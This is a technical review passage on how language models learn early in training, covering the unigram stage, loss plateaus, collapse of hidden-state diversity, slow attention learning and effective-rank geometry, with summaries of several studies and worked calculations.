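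Evidence from language models is less direct. In *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and measured the squared length of the average gradient relative to the average squared deviation of individual examples' gradients from it. This ratio was very high at the start, then fell. Gradients from different examples were therefore similar early in training, as we would expect if most of them mainly reflected word frequency. But the ratio doesn't show what the gradients had in common, which could include other features shared by all text.

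Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, set the final layer's bias to the log-unigram distribution before training. This bias adds the same vector of logits in every context. Their translation models learned more efficiently and performed better overall, and appeared to specialise more in aspects of language unrelated to frequency. This shows that a constant term can supply much of what a model learns in the unigram stage.

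Many researchers describe the unigram stage as a case of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI must study training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks instead favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that these happen to be simple. The two accounts are hard to separate for word frequency, because it is both the simplest statistic in the text and the one to which every token contributes.

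### What random context dependence costs

An untrained model's logits already vary with context, but not in a way that helps to predict the next token. To see what this costs, suppose a model has learned the frequencies perfectly and adds random noise:

logit(v) = ln f(v) + u(v)

Here *u* is normally distributed with mean zero and variance *s²*, takes new values in each context, and is unrelated to the next token. (This *s* is unrelated to the one in the linear-network formula.) The loss is minus the logit of the correct token plus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. The noise on the correct token averages out to zero, which leaves

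expected loss = H + average of ln Σ f(v) exp(u(v)) ≈ H + s²/2

where *H* is the entropy of the unigram distribution, the loss of a noiseless frequency predictor. The last step works because the average of exp(u) is exp(s²/2), and with a large vocabulary the weighted sum is usually close to that average. If a few tokens dominate, the cost is somewhat lower. With two equally common tokens it is about half as large.

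Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by 0.005 nats, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises it by about 0.5. For a rough estimate at the start of training, suppose that the readout weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, as in GPT-2, and that normalisation gives a hidden state with 768 coordinates a length of about 27.7. The logits then have a standard deviation of about 0.55, which adds 0.15 nats to the loss. Context dependence accounts for at most that much, since some of the variation between logits is the same in every context. Learning frequencies can lower the loss by much more, but reducing context dependence also lowers it from the first step.

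Some of the variation may be useful. Multiply the context-dependent part by a factor *a*, and let *g* be how much it favours the correct token on average, compared with a token drawn by frequency. For small variations, the change in loss relative to a pure frequency predictor is approximately

−a·g + a²·s²/2

which is lowest at a = g/s². An untrained model has a = 1 and *g* near zero, so training reduces the context-dependent part. With s² = 0.3 and g = 0.03, the best factor is 0.1. Training would then remove 90% of the variation even though it contained some useful information. Once *g* exceeds *s²*, training strengthens the context-dependent part instead.

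The calculation predicts context suppression in the model's outputs. It doesn't determine what happens to the hidden states, because at least three changes can reduce the noise and lower the loss by the same amount. The readout can stop responding to the directions that vary, in which case a probe could still find the context. The earlier layers can write less context into the hidden state, in which case the omitted context is lost. Or the shared mean can grow while normalisation keeps the total length fixed, which leaves the context present but small.

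Published theory supports this half of the explanation less well than the first. The exact solutions in Rubruck et al. start from very small weights, so training has little noise to remove. The papers by Kosson et al. and Meister et al. address other questions. It follows from the definition of the loss that noise increases it, but direct measurements are needed to test whether real models reduce this noise before they learn to use context.

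### A model with nothing but frequency to learn

In a January 2026 blog post, *Unigram toy model is surprisingly rich*, Liu removed context from the problem. The model is given one token and predicts another, but the two are drawn independently from the same distribution. The probability of the token of rank *i* is proportional to 1/i^α. With α = 1 this is Zipf's law, which roughly describes word frequencies in natural language. The model has only an embedding and a readout, and its lowest possible loss is the entropy of the distribution.

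A model can learn token frequencies with a single embedding dimension. With ten tokens and one-dimensional embeddings, the loss converged to the entropy of the token distribution. If the embedding and readout are separate, an exact solution sets every embedding to 1 and each readout entry to the token's log-probability, so the hidden state always equals its mean.

Many models, including the one in the NanoGPT code, use the same weights for the embedding and the readout. With shared weights, Liu's one-dimensional model has no exact solution. Identical predictions after every token require identical embeddings, but identical embeddings also mean identical readout entries, which would give every token the same probability. In practice, training reached a good compromise, with embeddings that were similar in size but still distinguishable. Liu later added that normalisation after the embedding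 makes the exact solution possible again.

Liu then gave the model more dimensions than it needed, 100 for 100 tokens, and measured the effective dimension of the embeddings, which is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 100 if it is spread evenly over all of them. The embeddings collapsed to a lower effective dimension during training, and higher learning rates made the collapse worse. In a related experiment on lowering the learning rate late in training, Liu suggests that many coordinates move in similar directions at once, so their combined effect overshoots. The same effect may contribute to the collapse.

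Effective dimension describes how token embeddings differ from one another, so a low value isn't the same as representation collapse in the hidden states. In the toy model, the current token also doesn't help predict the next, so there is no useful context to lose. The model shows that learning frequencies can be enough to produce low-dimensional embeddings, but not that a transformer loses useful context in the process.

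### The plateau near 7.5

Liu also connected the toy model to a training curve from Kosson and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 models with and without learning-rate warmup. Without warmup, the loss fell faster at first, but it was soon higher than with warmup and stayed higher. Liu observed that the curve becomes slightly "sticky" at a loss of about 7.5.

NanoGPT's readout has 50,304 rows, as Pythia-160M's does. Under Zipf's law, the most common of 50,304 tokens would make up 8.8% of the text and the rarest about one token in 574,000. The relevant losses are:

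| Predictor | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every token | 10.83 |
| Exact Zipf frequencies, no context | 7.57 |
| Approximate plateau without warmup | 7.5 |

Learning the frequencies would thus lower the loss by 3.26 nats, almost exactly to the plateau. Liu proposes, as "only a hypothesis", that large early steps make the model rely too much on token frequencies and miss subtler patterns, drawing it to a unigram "saddle-point solution" that it needs time to escape. A saddle point is a place where the loss is flat but some directions still lead down.

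The numerical match is weak evidence because the entropy is sensitive to the exponent: it would be 8.57 nats with α = 0.9 and 6.47 with α = 1.1. Real token frequencies follow Zipf's law only approximately, so a better test would compare the loss plateau with the measured unigram entropy of the training text. It would also compare the model's predictions with the unigram distribution, since a model can reach a loss of 7.5 with different predictions.

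Kosson and colleagues explain the lasting gap differently. In their account, early gradients are so similar that a step of a given size changes the internal representations a great deal, which may damage the network's nonlinear units. The two explanations are compatible, since a shared push towards word frequencies could cause the large changes. But warmup can't determine whether the unigram stage occurs, because Belrose and colleagues found the stage in models with short and long warmups. At most, Liu's hypothesis explains why some models stay in it longer. In a related post, *Sparse attention 1*, Liu (2026) allows that sticky plateaus may be less relevant for large models.

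### When a simple solution holds training back

Whether a frequency predictor sits at a saddle point depends on what its hidden states contain. In the earlier cabinet example, the hidden states might be (1, b) after "keys" and (1, −b) after "key", with readout rows (0, a) for "are" and (0, −a) for "is". When *a* and *b* are near zero, increasing *a* lowers the loss at a rate of 0.8·b, and increasing *b* lowers it at a rate of 0.8·a.

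If b = 1 and a = 0, the context is present but unused, and the readout gets a large gradient and starts to grow immediately. If both are zero, neither gets any gradient, because each affects the output only when the other is nonzero. If both start small, they grow together exponentially. Under plain gradient descent, they take about 3.7 units of training time to reach 0.2 from 0.01, but only 0.9 from 0.1.

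A model is unlikely to hold clear, useful context in its last hidden state for long without beginning to use it, so a long plateau at the unigram distribution would suggest that useful context is weak in the hidden states as well as in the readout. This reasoning is only a rough guide for real networks, where many signals compete and the optimiser rescales the updates.

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, proved a more general result about plateaus. In their task, a different random n-gram model generates each sequence, so the transformer has to work out the probabilities from the sequence itself. A k-gram estimator finds earlier places where the last k−1 tokens also occurred and calculates how often each token came next. For k = 1, it calculates how often each token has appeared in the sequence so far.

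The proof starts from the gradient of the loss, which is the average product of the prediction error and each weight's effect on the log-probabilities. If this effect depends only on the last few tokens, errors that come from ignoring earlier tokens cancel out in the average. If the model's predictions are also correct given those last few tokens, the gradient is zero, even though a better solution exists.

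Varre and colleagues showed that a simplified transformer comes close to this condition when it implements a k-gram estimator with k below *n*. The transformer has two attention layers, no feed-forward layers, and orthogonal token embeddings, and its first layer attends by position alone. The gradient vanishes only as the sequence length and the weights approach infinity, so Varre and colleagues call these solutions "near-stationary".

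They illustrated the result by training a model on trigram sequences of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of five. At first, both attention heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly over the preceding tokens. On a later plateau, both attended to the previous token, which made the model a bigram estimator. Finally, one head shifted to the token before that, and the model became a trigram estimator. In a separate run on 4-gram sequences, the plateaus in the loss matched the losses of the simpler estimators.

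The "unigram" solution here counts the tokens in the current sequence, so it already uses context, unlike the unigram distribution of a training corpus. The random n-gram models also treat all five tokens alike, so every token is equally common across the training set and there are no overall frequencies to learn. The result helps to explain why a model might pause before learning longer n-grams, but it doesn't explain the unigram stage in language models.

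The shape of the loss doesn't fully explain the order of the later stages either. Under certain assumptions, an estimator that uses only the token two places back is also near-stationary, so the loss alone doesn't determine that the model learns to use the nearest token first. Varre and colleagues say their analysis covers fixed properties of the loss, and they leave the path of training for future work.

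The same reasoning, applied to overall frequencies, shows that not every frequency predictor is at a saddle point. In Liu's exact solution, all embeddings equal 1. In real text, some tokens precede common words more often than others do. Slightly raising the embedding of such a token makes the model favour common words after it, which lowers the loss. A small change to the embeddings can therefore lower the loss below that of the frequency solution whenever the current token helps to predict the next.

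### The first training steps in closed form

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest term in each weight matrix for only the first steps of gradient descent. The transformer it analyzes has attention and position information but no feed-forward layers. Each token has its own coordinate in the hidden state, the initial weights are zero or very small, and each step uses the whole dataset.

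After *n* steps at learning rate η, the output matrix (the readout) is approximately nηB, where the entry of *B* for current token *i* and next token *j* is

B(i, j) = P(i) [P(j | i) − 1/V]

and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. This is a table of bigram probabilities relative to chance, weighted by how common the current token is. The value matrices, which determine what attention copies from earlier positions, grow in proportion to η². The matrices that determine where attention looks grow in proportion to η⁴.

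The order arises because, when the weights start at zero, the value matrices get no gradient until the output matrix has begun to change, and the attention pattern gets none until both have. At a learning rate of 0.005, the coefficients after five steps are 0.025 for the output matrix, 0.00025 for the value matrices and about 0.00000002 for the attention pattern. These multiply matrices of different sizes, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show how far behind the attention pattern starts.

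Im and colleagues checked the formulas on a three-layer model of this kind, trained on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. With a learning rate of 0.05, the loss fell from chance level, 8.00, to 5.35 over 100 passes through the data. The cosine similarity between each trained weight matrix and its formula stayed above 0.7 throughout. Removing the part of the output matrix that its formula describes raised the loss to 8.29. Doing the same to each value matrix raised it to between 6.19 and 6.53, while for the attention matrices the loss never exceeded 5.36.

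Earlier words clearly affected this model's predictions, since removing part of what attention copies raised the loss by around one nat. Which of those words received the most attention hardly mattered yet. A model that averages the preceding words almost evenly has information about which words came before but little about their order. It is much like the models without word order that GPT-2 resembled early in training in Choshen and colleagues' study. Im and colleagues also found that, early in training, their formulas closely matched the relationships between tokens in Pythia-1.4B, which does have feed-forward layers, except in its first attention layer.

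The theory begins with bigrams and has no separate unigram stage. Its assumptions largely rule one out, because giving each token its own coordinate puts the vectors for different tokens at right angles. Under Zipf's law with 3,000 words, the mean of these vectors would have only about 2% of the squared length of each, so the tokens have little in common through which training could shift all their predictions at once. Rubruck and colleagues' non-overlapping digits removed the constant solution for a similar reason. Common words still get high entries throughout the bigram table because they follow many different tokens. But the formulas explain why bigrams are learned before wider context, not why overall frequency is learned before bigrams.

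*Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about token embeddings. In its simplified feed-forward network, the contribution of additional context tokens to an embedding's gradient is multiplied by the initial weight size once for each token. If that size is 1/256, one additional token makes the contribution about 256 times smaller, and two make it about 65,000 times smaller. This suppression fades as the weights grow. In a transformer with 0.7 billion parameters, similarities between the embeddings of 200 common tokens came to match similarities in what follows those tokens. The match peaked early in training, then weakened to a stable level.

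These embeddings again learn a bigram statistic first, so the result mainly concerns later stages. But it suggests one way a shared direction could form. The distributions that follow different tokens all partly resemble the unigram distribution, and this common part pushes all their embeddings the same way. Yao and colleagues studied the extreme case with a modular addition task in which every number, taken alone, was followed by the same distribution of answers. Early in training, the embeddings of all the numbers pointed in almost the same direction, and the model could not learn the task.

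The same model did better at this stage with fixed random embeddings than when it trained its embeddings. The random vectors already distinguished the numbers. Training largely erased those distinctions before the model learned to use them, and the model then had to build new ones.

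## Experiments that change how training goes

Saved checkpoints record only what happened during training, so to test a cause, researchers have to change one part of training and see what else changes, as Yao and colleagues did when they held their model's embeddings fixed. Gopalani and Hu (2025) made a series of such changes in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, using a task so simple that they knew which earlier tokens a correct model needs at every step.

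### A plateau on an addition task

In the moving-window-sum task, the model reads 16 random numbers from 1 to 16 and a separator, then has to write 16 numbers. The first copies the first input, and each later one is the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). If the inputs start 3, 9, 12, the correct output starts 3, 12, 4. A transformer with one layer and one attention head can learn to do this perfectly.

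Every training step used 256 new sequences, so the model could not succeed by memorising. Gopalani and Hu also left the softmax out of the attention calculation, because it can make gradients vanish and might have slowed learning by itself. When they put it back, the plateau was longer but the other results were similar.

The loss soon levelled off, barely moved between steps 50 and 150, and later dropped suddenly. During the plateau, the model copied the first number correctly but did badly on the rest, often writing the same number several times in a row. The share of neighbouring numbers in its outputs that were equal rose from a small value before training to about 80% within roughly 50 steps, compared with about 6% in correct outputs.

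The hidden states became more alike at the same time. In the last layer, the average cosine similarity between different output positions, excluding the first, rose to about 0.95. It was low in the untrained model, which had the same architecture and the same type of data, so training must have caused this representation collapse. Some deep transformers have nearly parallel hidden states before training because many layers of random attention average the tokens together, but that effect would have been present at step 0. The collapse also occurred with plain gradient descent, so it isn't specific to Adam.

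It arose in the attention layer. Just after that layer, the hidden states quickly grew longer and became parallel, while just before it their length hardly changed and they didn't become parallel. This suggests that attention was adding much the same large vector at every position.

As in the cabinet example, a vector like that can outweigh context without removing it. If the individual parts of the hidden states are at right angles to this shared part and to one another, a cosine similarity of 0.95 between hidden states means each individual part is about 23% as long as the shared part.

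The prefix-sum task helps to interpret the collapse. Each output is the running total modulo 17, so neighbouring numbers in a correct output are never equal. The model didn't learn to repeat neighbours, but early in training it used only a few different numbers, and similarity still reached 0.8. The model can therefore develop a form of repetition even without repetition in its training data.

In the other task, all 16 outputs equal the first input. The loss had no noticeable plateau, and a single gradient step raised the similarity to about 0.5. A correct model can have the same hidden state at every output position, as long as that state differs between sequences that start with different numbers. Gopalani and Hu's measure compares positions within a sequence, so it can be high even in a model that uses context perfectly. Testing whether context is missing would require comparing hidden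 states across sequences.

### Changing where attention looks

Attention began to improve before the loss did. The share of total attention on the correct positions rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, some of it during the plateau, while repetition and similarity were already falling. To test whether slow learning in attention prolongs the plateau, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant throughout training in some runs. In others, they took weights from a fully trained model, froze them, and trained everything else from scratch.

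| Change to training | Peak similarity | Loss plateau |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.95 | Long |
| Attention on correct positions multiplied by 10 | About 0.6, briefly | Shorter |
| Attention on correct positions multiplied by 0.5 or 0.2 | High for longer | Longer |
| Trained query and key weights, which determine where attention looks | About 0.45 | Nearly gone |
| All trained attention weights | About 0.15 | Nearly gone |
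| Trained feed-forward network | Still collapses | Still long |
| Trained embeddings and readout | Still collapses | Still long |

The runs with trained attention also used trained embeddings, but trained embeddings didn't help without trained attention, so the attention weights must have made the difference. The tenfold increase also worked when Gopalani and Hu introduced it at step 25, 50 or 75, and similarity then fell immediately. Attention could evidently still access the information that distinguishes the positions.

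In the last row of the table, a model given a fully trained readout from the first step still collapsed and got stuck, so an untrained readout was not what held it back. The comparison is imperfect, because the new layers had to adapt to a readout that had trained alongside different layers. On this task, the hidden states probably lacked the numbers they needed, rather than containing them unused, because attention had not yet learned to fetch them.

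These experiments show that attention controls how long the plateau lasts and how severe the collapse becomes. They don't show that the collapse itself delays learning, since every change that reduced it also improved attention. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention learns so slowly. One possible reason is that finding one correct position barely lowers the loss until the model also finds the other and learns to add the two inputs. A model that knows only one input can rule out just one of the 17 possible answers, which lowers its loss by about 0.06 nats out of 2.83.

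Later work extends the finding to other tasks. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a task in which each output depends on three of 16 earlier bits. When they biased attention towards the correct bits, the model learned the task almost instantly. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) reports that when a task requires several such patterns, transformers learn them in stages, starting with the statistically most important.

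Baherwani and colleagues also tested Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They found the first checkpoint that correctly completed a given prompt, such as a repeated run of digits, and copied only its attention patterns into the checkpoint before it. Copying the patterns of 16 attention heads was enough to recover most of the difference between the two checkpoints in the probability of the correct token.

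The earlier model could therefore already use the information, but its attention wasn't supplying it. This is good evidence that attention limits specific skills in real language models. It is weaker evidence about the unigram stage, because these skills appeared at widely varying times in different training runs and the researchers chose the heads whose patterns made the most difference.

### The collapse in Pythia and OLMo

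Gopalani and Hu tested whether language models also collapse early in training by giving 100 science questions to early checkpoints of four Pythia models, with 14 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Each model generated eight tokens per question, and the researchers compared the last-layer hidden states that produced them. The average similarity between these states was between 0.4 and 0.65 in the untrained models and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many outputs were a single token repeated, such as a line break.

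For OLMo-2 7B, similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest trained checkpoint, to about 0.43 by step 600. This means the individual part described above went from about a quarter as long as the shared part to slightly longer.

Repeated output could produce high similarity by itself, because a model that repeatedly receives its own line breaks as input starts from the same embedding each time. Gopalani and Hu got similar results when they sampled tokens from the models' predicted probabilities, which should give more varied text, so repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But they again compared positions within one text, which does not directly test for missing context.

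### Is the plateau a unigram stage?

Pythia's hidden states became similar within the first few steps, shortly before its loss on Belrose and colleagues' random text reached its low point (steps 64 to 256). This timing suggests a connection, because it is what one would expect if the model first builds a large shared component in its hidden states and uses it to predict common tokens everywhere. This evidence is only indirect, though, because Gopalani and Hu did not compare the Pythia models' predictions with the unigram distribution.

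The plateau on the addition task differs in at least one respect, since the possible outputs are almost equally frequent. After the first output, the number 0 is correct 6.25% of the time and every other number 5.86%. Knowing these frequencies gives practically the same loss as guessing evenly among the 17 numbers, whereas knowing the token frequencies in English text lowers the loss a great deal.

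Repetition is also a poor guide to what such a model has learned. When the probabilities are nearly equal, a slight but constant bias toward one number is enough for the model to output it every time. A model can therefore repeat itself in 80% of cases even when each answer is only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

The unigram stage and the flat stretch of loss on the addition task both come before the model has learned to attend to the particular tokens it needs. A language model can leave the unigram stage gradually, through bigrams and then longer sequences, because the preceding word alone improves its predictions considerably. On the addition task, a model gains almost nothing until several parts work together, which would explain why the loss stays flat and then drops. The addition task can therefore explain how poor attention keeps hidden states alike, but it can't establish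 that poor attention causes the unigram stage.

### Forcing small language models to collapse

In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) deliberately made healthy language models collapse. They trained models with 9 and 11 million parameters on educational web text and, between steps 1,500 and 3,000, gradually weakened the skip connection to 2% of its normal strength. The skip connection carries each token's own vector forward from block to block.

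The hidden states collapsed until they differed from one another almost entirely along a single direction. Hofmann and Mäder subtracted the average hidden state before measuring this, so a large shared component can't explain the result, although it might have if they had used cosine similarity. Attention became nearly uniform, and the loss rose to between 7.55 and 7.63 nats, close to the 7.64 nats of a predictor that uses only token frequencies on this text. Models of the same kind that had not collapsed had losses 1.73 to 1.94 nats lower.

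This is good evidence that a severe collapse is enough to bring a small language model's loss back to about that of a frequency predictor. The ordinary unigram stage may have a different cause, because the skip connection works normally in ordinary training.

The two researchers then tried to repair the models by adding a term to the loss that rewarded more varied hidden states. None of the 40 attempts in the main study succeeded. In 17 of the 18 collapsed models they examined, the gradient on the query and key weights was below one millionth in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy models. If all tokens look the same, moving attention from one to another doesn't change the output, so training gets no signal about where attention should go.

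Restoring the skip connection without changing any weights increased this gradient at least ten-million-fold. When Hofmann and Mäder brought the connection back gradually, the hidden states of all 18 models became varied again. However, the models had not fully recovered when the runs ended, as their losses were still 0.21 to 0.56 nats above those of healthy models.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary training, they left the skip connection alone and multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps. The hidden states collapsed within ten steps, but gradients still reached the attention weights, and the hidden states of all eight models became varied again without intervention. With a learning rate 32 times higher, none of the models recovered before the runs ended, although their hidden states were becoming more varied. The short collapse in Pythia and OLMo looks more like the collapse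 at the 16-fold learning rate than the one caused by a weakened skip connection.

High similarity between hidden states doesn't always harm a model. In *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion*, Tokarchuk, Nachesa and colleagues (2026) followed translation models through 50,000 training steps and found no clear collapse in the last hidden states before the readout, though a collapse of a few hundred steps might not stand out over so long a run. When they trained the output token embeddings to spread out more, these hidden states became more alike, yet translation improved. This is a reason not to use similarity as a measure of quality.

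### Supplying word frequencies from the start

Meister and colleagues tested the role of frequency more directly by building it into the output bias of their translation models before training. They compared these models with others whose bias started at zero and with models that had no bias, using five random seeds for each.

Over the first 20,000 steps, the models with the frequency bias had better average translation scores on five of six datasets. Their final scores were comparable or better on five of six. The gain in speed is therefore clearer than the gain in final quality. The faster improvement shows that learning word frequencies takes up training time that can be used for other learning. These models effectively start training in the unigram stage, so the results don't show that a model can do without it.

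In the models whose bias started at zero, the bias hardly changed during training, but their predictions still approached the unigram distribution, so they must have learned the frequencies in other weights. Without the bias, a model can only do this by combining a shared component of the hidden states with the readout, as in the previous section's calculation. If that component causes representation collapse, a model that starts with a frequency bias should collapse less. Meister and colleagues did not measure this, but it would be simple to test.

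They looked at whether the rest of the network then encoded less about frequency. In ordinary models, the average probability given to the correct token rises with the token's frequency, even when the bias is removed after training. In models that had started with the frequency bias, removing it appeared to reverse the trend, so that the rest of the network gave correct tokens a higher average probability when they were rare than when they were common.

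This shows that the bias was supplying the frequencies, but we should expect some reversal in any good model with such a bias. If a word makes up 5% of the text and has a probability of 50% in some context, the rest of the network has to raise its probability tenfold. If a word makes up one token in 100,000 and has a probability of 10%, the rest of the network has to raise it ten-thousandfold. The reversal therefore describes how the model divides prediction between the bias and the rest of the network. It doesn't establish that the hidden states contain less information about frequency or more about context.

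Meister and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, rewarding models for moving away from the unigram distribution during the first part of training and then returning to the usual loss. These models ended up no better than ordinary ones, and sometimes worse. The result mainly suggests that forcing a model away from word frequencies isn't a useful shortcut. It is weaker evidence that a model needs to learn frequencies first, because the reward also discourages good predictions, which overlap a lot with word frequencies.

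No one appears to have repeated the bias experiment in a decoder-only language model, the type that Pythia and GPT-2 belong to. GPT-2 has no output bias at all, as *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) points out, so researchers would have to add one. In Pythia, the readout itself encodes token frequencies from very early in training, according to *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024). The results from translation may not carry over, because a translation model can also draw on a complete sentence in another language. (Experiments that change the readout's learning rate, which a later section describes, test its role in language models more directly.)

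### Early structure in artificial languages

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) found in *Structure Before Collapse* that hidden states can record much about meaning very early in training, when they may still be nearly parallel. In the simplest of their three artificial languages, a transformer reads an arbitrary number, a colour such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle", and then predicts a label such as "red circle". The eight labels are equally common, and nothing in them shows that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

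After 30 training steps, the hidden states were grouped by shared colour and shape. Examples with one attribute in common were closer together than examples with none, even when their labels differed. Over 10,000 steps this pattern weakened, and in the larger models the distances between hidden states for different labels became more equal.

The colour comes before the shape in each example, so hidden states at the last position can reflect the colour only if attention has brought it there. A transformer therefore does not have to go through a stage without context. But the labels are equally common, so the model has no differences in frequency to learn. In the second language the labels had unequal frequencies, which is closer to real text, and similar groups still formed early. However, the researchers did not check whether the model's predictions first approached the label frequencies.

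Zhao and colleagues explain the grouping with a simplified model that adds up vectors for the input's features, scales the sum to a fixed length and passes it to a fixed readout. Suppose there are five examples of each label, and the model starts with nearly equal predictions. The first gradient step then moves the hidden state for a red circle towards the readout rows of the different labels with these weights:

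- 11 for "red circle" itself
- 5 for each label that shares its colour or its shape
- 0 for each label that shares neither

This happens because every red example changes the same vector for "red", which moves towards all the red labels at once. The readout is fixed in this calculation, so the groups can form without any training of the readout. A shared input feature has a similar effect to the shared push towards common words in the previous section, but it acts on only some of the contexts.

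These results don't necessarily conflict with Gopalani and Hu's, because hidden states can be almost parallel while the small differences between them are arranged by meaning. Zhao and colleagues took the dot products of all pairs of hidden states and correlated them with the number of attributes each pair shares. Adding a constant to every dot product doesn't change the correlation. For example, if the dot products are 102 for pairs that share two attributes, 101 for one and 100 for none, the correlation is perfect. But if all the hidden states have the same length, even pairs that share no attributes have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

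Unlike in ordinary language modelling, the models trained on the artificial languages made only one prediction per sequence and saw the same data thousands of times. Zhao and colleagues say that training on fresh text may well change the results. The kind of structure also matters. Grouping by meaning peaked later in their third language, where the relevant word depends on the sentence's tree structure.

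Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, found a larger delay. They trained a small BERT-style model on an artificial grammar with two patterns, BAA and ABA, where each letter stands for a category of 20 tokens. Tokens of category M appear with BAA, and tokens of category N appear with ABA. Both patterns contain two A tokens and one B token, so the model has to recognise the order of the tokens, rather than count which ones occur together, to tell M from N.

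The model had separated A from B by step 4,000, but it didn't separate M from N until later, by step 39,200. In a control language where M and N both appeared with the same pattern, a model never separated them, even with 15 times as much training. Wang and colleagues measured vectors for single tokens, not hidden states in context, so their timings aren't directly comparable with the others. Still, the colours and shapes that models grouped within 30 steps belong to individual tokens, and a model can detect them without using word order. Finding that kind of structure early doesn't mean a model has learned how the words in its context relate to one another.

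## The geometry of hidden states early in training

Gopalani and Hu compared hidden states two at a time. Researchers can also measure how many directions the hidden states from many texts vary in. If they vary in only a few directions early in training, the model may be ignoring context, but this pattern can have other causes, and such states can still hold a lot of information.

### Measuring the spread

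To measure the spread, researchers subtract the average hidden state and find the direction along which the remaining vectors vary most, then the next, and so on. The variance along each direction is an eigenvalue of the cloud's covariance matrix. If p(i) is the share of the total variance along direction *i*, then

effective rank = exp[ −Σ p(i) ln p(i) ]

If the variance is spread evenly over *k* directions, the effective rank is *k*. A similar measure, the participation ratio, is 1 / Σ p(i)² and gives less weight to minor directions. These clouds all have four dimensions:

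| Shares of variance | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Eigenvalue decay is how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. Researchers fit a power law in which the variance along direction *i* is proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α means that the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. With α = 1, four directions have variances in the ratio 1 : 0.5 : 0.33 : 0.25, and the effective rank is 3.5. With α = 2, the ratio is 1 : 0.25 : 0.11 : 0.06, and the effective rank is 2.4.

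Adding the same vector to every hidden state changes neither measure, but it can raise cosine similarity to almost 1. Nearly parallel hidden states and a low effective rank are therefore separate findings. For example, the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions but have an effective rank of only 1.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li, Agrawal and colleagues applied both measures to checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion (*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, 2025). They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 sequences of web text, up to 512 tokens long, and recorded the last-layer hidden state at the end of each sequence.

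While the learning rate was warming up, the effective rank of the hidden states fell rapidly. It then grew two- to threefold and fell again as variance concentrated in the main directions. The loss fell almost steadily throughout, so these changes don't show in an ordinary training curve. Li and colleagues found the same three phases in intermediate layers and in models with fewer than a billion parameters. They had only one training run per model, so they couldn't tell how much the phases vary by chance.

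To relate the phases to n-grams, the study compared Pythia's predictions with those of an n-gram model. This model finds the longest stretch of text just before the predicted token that also occurs in the training corpus, and counts what followed it there. On the trivia questions, this stretch was four tokens or shorter in 72% of cases. In the models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, agreement with the n-gram predictions rose during the expansion and peaked near its end. It then levelled off or fell slightly during the compression, when most of the improvement on the trivia questions occurred.

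The expansion therefore coincides with learning short contexts. Li and colleagues did not compare the models' predictions with the unigram distribution, so their results do not establish that the collapse before the expansion is the unigram stage.

In OLMo-2 7B, repetitive text evidently lasted longer than nearly parallel hidden states, which also suggests caution about equating the two. Gopalani and Hu found that the similarity between this model's hidden states had already fallen to about 0.43 by step 600. At step 1,000, the model still produced loops such as "The first part of the 19th century was the first part". A model that repeats a whole phrase must also be using some of the preceding tokens.

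Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model that sorts inputs into classes, which stand for next tokens. The model first separated the common classes. Its effective rank then rose as the model became more confident about them, and fell when the model began to separate the rare ones. The rank fell because the model had fewer dimensions than classes and reused the strongest directions. When all classes were equally common, or when there were enough dimensions, the effective rank rose and levelled off without falling.

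Unequal frequencies and a narrow hidden state are enough to produce all three phases in this model, but its inputs are at right angles to one another, so they lack the shared component that pushes a language model towards common words in every context. The simplified model supports a link between frequency and geometry, but it doesn't model the unigram stage. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

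### When the geometry changes in Pythia-1.4B

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, dated the change more closely in one Pythia model. They used 96 long documents (books, scientific papers and government reports) and followed two quantities from layer to layer:

document distinguishability: u = |δ|² / √(tr C²)

document dimension: d = (tr C)² / tr C²

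Here *C* is the covariance of the hidden states within one document, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and δ is the difference between the document's average hidden state and the average for the other documents. The dimension is again the participation ratio. Distinguishability is high when a document's hidden states lie close together and far from those of other documents.

In eight trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the hidden states soon entered the same small region, around u = 1.08 and d = 117, and stayed there through the remaining layers. In 156 runs with random weights, they usually drifted towards one of two extremes, where either the hidden states within a document varied in very few directions, or they varied in very many and the documents were hard to tell apart. Song and colleagues call the central region the "working phase" and the area around it the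 "drifting phase". The names describe where hidden states go as they pass through the layers, so a model in the working phase does not necessarily perform well.

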